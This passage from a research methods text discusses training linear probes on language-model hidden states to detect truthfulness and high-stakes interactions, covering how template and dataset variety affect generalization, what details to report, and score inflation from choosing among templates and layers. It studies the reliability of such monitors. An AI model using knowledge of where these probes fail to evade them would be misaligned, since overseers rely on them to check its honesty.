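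Varied training data helped more in David and colleagues' experiment, where adding typing errors to the training prompts reduced the loss on prompts with errors from 12.0 points to 3.7. The errors were in the item, though, and the training and test errors were presumably of similar kinds. Marks and Tegmark similarly found that adding negated city statements to the training data improved generalization largely because the probe did better on other negated statements. Both results suggest that varied training data help most with the kinds of variation they contain. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe on both ordinary and "opposite day" prompts, it still reversed after other conversations.

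The largest gain came from varying the datasets. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression on LLaMA-2-7B-chat with TruthfulQA alone, and it was 54.4% accurate on eight other datasets. Training on 41 datasets from other tasks raised this to 69.2%. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples. Each dataset had its own prompt template, so adding datasets also added templates, subjects and tasks, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

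There is analogous work on models' outputs. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) reports that training a model on more prompt formats generally improved its answers under held-out formats and reduced the spread between those formats. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 from new tasks. Training Llama-3.2-1B on several templates raised its score under the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363. But a gap of 40 to 57% between the best and worst templates remained across methods, and several of the multi-template methods lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score under the worst template.

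The analogy is limited because fine-tuning changes the hidden states, while training a probe can only find directions that already exist in them. Their most reliable strategy, keeping each training batch to one template, also has no obvious use for probes, because regularized logistic regression has a single best solution regardless of the order of the examples.

None of these experiments trained probes on an increasing number of templates and tested them on templates left out of training. A researcher could do this with the protocol above by repeating the mixed condition with one, two, four and eight templates while keeping the total at 400 prompts. Until someone does, mixing templates is a reasonable default for a supervised probe, but it does not replace testing on held-out templates.

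### What to report

Another researcher should be able to rebuild the exact sequence of tokens that the model received and the exact vector that the probe read. That requires:

- the full text of every template, including spaces and line endings
- the model's revision and the version of its chat template, with any date or default message that the template inserts
- the system prompt, and whether it was empty or missing if there was no text
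- whether the prompt ended with the assistant header, and any words already placed in the reply
- the layer and token that the probe read, or the averaging rule, including what happened to start-of-text tokens, tokens containing only spaces and overlong prompts
- whether the researcher centred the hidden states, and which items supplied the mean
- how items got their templates, and which templates stayed out of training
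- the number of templates tried, the score of each, and how the researcher chose the one reported

Publishing the token sequence for one complete prompt per template records the markup, the date and the line breaks at once. To guard against corrupted line endings, Noël's code also checks that the task text is identical in every condition before it computes a score.

Noël recommends reporting every template's score instead of a summary, together with the score of a content-free direction under the same procedure. Readers can't recover 12 individual scores from their mean.

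The number of templates tried matters because the best of several scores is partly luck. Suppose 12 templates all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measured score has an independent error of 0.02, which is about right for 500 balanced items. The highest of the 12 measured scores will average 0.83. If all the templates contain the same items, their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller.

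Trying probes at different layers also adds to the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues chose from 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, and scored them on the same prompts they used to choose. They say so, which lets readers allow for it, but choosing on one set of items and reporting the score on another would have avoided the problem. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) does this for the prompted models it compares with its probes. It tries four templates on a development set, picks the best for each model, and scores that template on separate test data. It also prints all four templates and the choice for each model.
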